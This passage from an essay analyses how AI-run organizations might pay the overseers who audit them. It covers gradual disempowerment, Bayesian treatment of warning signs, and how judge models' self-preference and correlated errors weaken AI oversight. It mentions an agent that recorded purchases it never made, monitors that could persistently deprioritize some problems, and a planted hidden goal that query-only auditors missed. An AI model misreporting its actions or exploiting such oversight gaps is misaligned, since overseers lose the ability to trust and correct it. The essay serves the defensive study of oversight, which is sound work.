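These arrangements could also be combined, with developers still paying their IVOs and a levy funding a public body to repeat a random sample of the assessments. The FRONTIER Act would already let the under secretary order a new assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, but it sets no minimum number of these checks and does not require a different IVO to carry them out. Random re-checks by someone the developer did not hire would give IVOs a stronger reason to be accurate, even if Congress let developers keep choosing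 and paying the first IVO.

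## What it would signal if AI-run organizations financed their overseers

Human executives signed the White House accord, and humans will presumably choose their companies' auditors. In an AI-run organization, AI systems make most operating decisions, whatever authority humans formally hold. Such an organization could choose an overseer, agree on a fee and pay it without any person considering it. Organizations that humans still control may often do the same, so this wouldn't necessarily mean that humans had lost control.

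### How close firms are

Andon Labs gives AI agents real businesses to run. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and now has a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson says these businesses have no human decision-makers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers. The café passed an inspection by Swedish labour authorities.

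Humans keep more control than Petersson's description suggests. Andon Labs itself employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay. In August 2026 Luna, the agent that manages the shop, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Luna had forgotten the policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026).

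The start-up Skyfall AI has bought three small digital businesses for its agents to run. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. One has more than doubled its monthly revenue, another earns about 3% less than when Skyfall bought it, and the third is too new to judge, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026).

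In larger companies, AI does much of the work, but people usually decide what the work should be. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and the model, Claude, made most of those about how to do it.

Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's own AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic used Claude to judge how automated each task was, so the figure depends partly on Claude's assessment of its own role.

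Andon's shop and Skyfall's businesses probably count as AI-run organizations, but Anthropic does not. None of these accounts describes an agent choosing or funding an overseer. Any conclusion about such payments is therefore an inference from human-run firms and research on AI models.

### Drift while formal controls remain

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people both because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces these people, institutions lose a reason to serve them, and deliberate control also becomes harder. This can happen even if no AI system seeks power, because companies that insist on close human supervision may lose business to those that do not.

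Elections and oversight boards could continue throughout this drift. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that boards might struggle to control the AI systems carrying out policy, and that reviewing those systems' decisions might require still more AI. In a single company, directors would still meet and approve the accounts, but the company's decisions would no longer follow what its owners and directors wanted.

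Another worry is that a company run mostly by agents would employ fewer people who could notice misconduct and object, as a KPMG partner did in reporting the firm's use of leaked inspection lists. But agents can keep detailed logs of what they do, which may give investigators more to work with than employees' memories.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that restrains it. In them, societies slide toward catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas Jedlička argues that history suggests people would organize, resist and change course. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice the problem and coordinate, but they argue that companies profiting from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

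Jedlička's objection is strong against a forecast for a whole society, especially since Kulveit and colleagues rely on argument and historical comparison rather than observations of institutions that have drifted. It is weaker against drift in one company, which might continue for months before outsiders had anything to protest.

If public alarm leads to demands for more oversight, AI-run organizations that are still under human control will spend more on it. Their payments to overseers would then be evidence that people were pushing back successfully.

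Kulveit and colleagues compare states funded by taxes on AI profits to states funded by oil. Neither depends much on its citizens' work, so neither has much financial reason to listen to them. By analogy, an overseer funded mainly by AI-run organizations might have less reason to listen to the public, even if a compulsory levy stopped any one payer from punishing it. But Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidize human participation in important sectors, so AI-generated money in an overseer's budget is not always a sign of drift.

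### When a payment is evidence

A sign is evidence of drift only if it is more likely in organizations that have drifted than in those that have not. Ordinary firms pay overseers, often because the law requires it. A drifted organization would probably pay its required fees too, if only because missing a payment would attract attention.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 AI-run organizations (5%) have drifted and the other 950 are sound. If 90% of the drifted organizations and 70% of the sound ones pay an overseer, 45 drifted and 665 sound organizations pay. Someone who sees a payment should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of drift only slightly, from 5% to about 6% (45 out of 710).

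Now suppose that 30% of drifted organizations and 2% of sound ones show some rarer pattern. That makes 15 drifted and 19 sound organizations, so the estimate rises to about 44%. The general formula is

P(drift | sign) = d × a / (d × a + (1 − d) × b),

where d is the estimate before seeing the sign, a is the share of drifted organizations that show it, and b is the share of sound ones that do.

| Illustrative sign | Share of drifted organizations | Share of sound organizations | Estimate if the sign is present | Estimate if it is absent |
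|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 70% | 6% | 2% |
| Rare | 30% | 2% | 44% | 4% |

The rare sign is much more informative when it appears, but its absence provides little reassurance because most organizations that have drifted do not show it either.

The result depends heavily on how often sound organizations show the sign. If 10% of them showed the rarer pattern instead of 2%, seeing it would raise the estimate to only 14%. Nobody has measured these rates for AI-run organizations. Human-run firms offer a rough baseline, but AI agents may buy services differently for harmless reasons.

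"Sound" here means only that humans still direct the organization. They may be directing it to do something dishonest.

### Patterns that could be warning signs

Five patterns might be more common in drifted organizations than in sound ones. Each also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Records that would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary payments beyond what the law requires | Customers, insurers or the public want more oversight | Who proposed the payment, its conditions, and any case the overseer was deciding |
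| Money that follows favourable findings | The contract already scheduled a payment for the next stage of work | The original contract, dates of draft findings, and payments after critical findings |
| A growing share of one overseer's budget | The organization has grown, or other payers have left | The fee formula, and changes in each payer's sales |
| Replacement of critical overseers | The old overseer was too expensive, made errors or had reached a limit on its term | The date the search began, competing bids, and an outsider's check of the disputed finding |
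| Payments no human principal asked for | A person gave the agent general authority to buy what the business needs | The agent's instructions and spending limits, approval records and bank statements |

Voluntary payments are probably the weakest warning sign, because companies with nothing to hide may want outsiders to confirm it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams'. If an AI-run organization did the same, the cost of the program would reveal little. It would be more worrying if the organization paid only one evaluator, and only while that evaluator was deciding whether to report a problem.

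A payment can properly follow a favourable finding. For example, drug companies start paying the FDA's annual product fee only after the agency approves a drug. An unscheduled donation a few days after a favourable draft report would be harder to explain, particularly if critical reports never led to one.

If an AI-run organization provides a growing share of its overseer's budget, that is also weak evidence of drift, for the same reasons that revenue concentration is a poor test of capture. The evidence is stronger if the organization chose to pay more when it had not grown and the fee formula had not changed.

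Human managers can produce any of the first four patterns on purpose. Vale, for example, replaced a dam inspector that, according to prosecutors, had refused to certify the dam as safe, and no AI was involved. These patterns may therefore be better evidence that someone is trying to influence the overseer than that humans have lost control of the organization. Either would justify having someone else repeat the overseer's work.

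Payments that no human asked for are the most relevant to drift, but they can be completely ordinary. *On Running a Real Business*, a post by the agent Luna, describes orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell art on consignment, and changes to employees' schedules. No human approved these decisions first, but Andon Labs had given Luna a shop to run, so they were roughly what the company wanted.

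An agent told to keep a business's licences current might pay an inspection fee in the same way. The payment would be more suspicious if the agent had no authority to make it, split it into smaller amounts to avoid approval, or repeated it after a person had objected. Even then, a badly written instruction or a software error could be the cause. Investigators could run the agent again with clearer instructions and see whether it still paid.

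The agent's records may not settle the question. Lichtenberg reports that during a test at Fortune, another Andon agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Investigators would need to compare the agent's logs with bank statements and the overseer's receipts.

They would also need permission to see the records and describe what they found. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers advance faster, which is a plausible reason. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. An AI-run organization's overseer would need at least those rights, because otherwise outsiders could not tell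 whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an inconvenient fact.

Several signs together are stronger evidence only if they are reasonably independent. In the illustration, one rare sign raises the estimate to 44%, and a second, independent sign of equal strength would raise it to 92%. But an organization that replaces its overseer may have to pay the new one more to learn how the business works. Counting the replacement and the higher fee as separate signs would then overstate the evidence.

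Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI. Companies could report payments to overseers separately in the spending figures. That would help establish how common such payments are in sound organizations, the figure most needed for the calculation.

### Overseers that use the developer's AI

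An overseer of a human-run firm may rely on that firm's data or former employees. An overseer of an AI developer may also use the developer's models to read documents, write tests and grade the results. The developer could then influence the overseer's work without paying the overseer anything.

METR uses its free access to developers' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If an overseer's daily work depends on such access, losing it could hurt nearly as much as losing a fee, though METR's free access doesn't show that its findings are biased. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarize information too sensitive for an auditor to read directly. The auditor would then need to know which model wrote the summary and who could alter that model.

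The most obvious risk is that a model may favour its own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this bias persists even when models grade against specific criteria. On a coding test, it was especially strong when the model recognized an answer as its own. The bias can extend to related models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle images and text, and found a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings between different models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, showed relatively little bias toward its own output.

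Some earlier research probably exaggerated how much models favor their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that when a strong model prefers its own answers to a weak model's, it may be right. To measure bias, researchers need to know which answer is better.

Models may also favour the companies that make them. In word-association tasks, models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives more than with those of competitors, according to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025). When researchers gave a model a false identity, its preferences shifted to match. Word associations are far from a safety audit, but the result suggests that, as a simple precaution, an overseer could avoid telling the model which company made it and remove company names from the material it grades.

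Using the same model to write a test and to mark it makes the bias worse. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found this in translation tests, where the bias was large enough to change which model ranked first. An overseer that lets a developer's model do both jobs could get similarly biased results.

Hiding names does not help if the grader and the model it examines tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. When both gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

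A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose two models each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their errors are independent, both miss the same fault 1% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of r, the figure is

0.1² + r × 0.1 × 0.9.

With r = 0.25, both miss 3.25% of faults, more than three times as many. The illustration uses that value because *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a similar correlation when pairs of models judged whether the same claims were true. The correlation could be higher when one model checks another's work.

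Using models from different developers helps only partly, since the same study found that combining model families made errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. A different kind of AI may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster type of judge, and found that the two kinds made many of the same errors. It tested only two decision models, and unclear grading conventions may explain some of the agreement.

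An overseer might also fail to notice that a developer had trained a model to protect the company's interests. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, describe an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. Dillingham et al. give no evidence that any company has trained a model to deceive its auditors, but an overseer that can only query a model would have trouble ruling it out.

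Automated monitors already determine much of what human reviewers see. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity each week for further checks, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, according to IT之家. People could hardly read all the others, but if the system consistently gave one type of problem a low priority, they might never learn of it. They would have a chance to find out if they also read a small random sample of records, including some the monitors did not flag.

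An overseer could also plant known faults in the material that a developer's model checks and count how many the model finds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* makes a similar recommendation, to test each pairing of judge and model against known answers. Planting faults would be more informative than asking a second model whether the first did a good job, though it would not reveal how the first model handles faults nobody has thought of.

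### Many organizations that share one model

Suppose 40 AI-run organizations each supply 2.5% of an overseer's budget. The overseer's revenue is diversified by the usual measures of concentration, and it can easily afford to lose one payer. But if the same model makes spending decisions for all 40, they might all respond to a critical finding by cutting their voluntary payments, even without communicating, and the overseer could lose its whole budget.

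Organizations that share a model but not an owner would have different instructions, customers and finances, so the model might behave quite differently in each. Researchers could check whether the model affects payments to overseers by comparing organizations in the same industry that use different models. If those using one model all changed their payments soon after it was updated, and the others did not, the model would be a more likely cause than industry conditions.

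The same caution applies to counting warning signs. If twenty organizations make the same strange payment, all twenty could have inherited one harmless error from the model they share. As evidence of widespread drift, the payments would then be closer to one observation than to twenty. Correcting the error in a few randomly chosen organizations and seeing whether their payments stopped would test this explanation.
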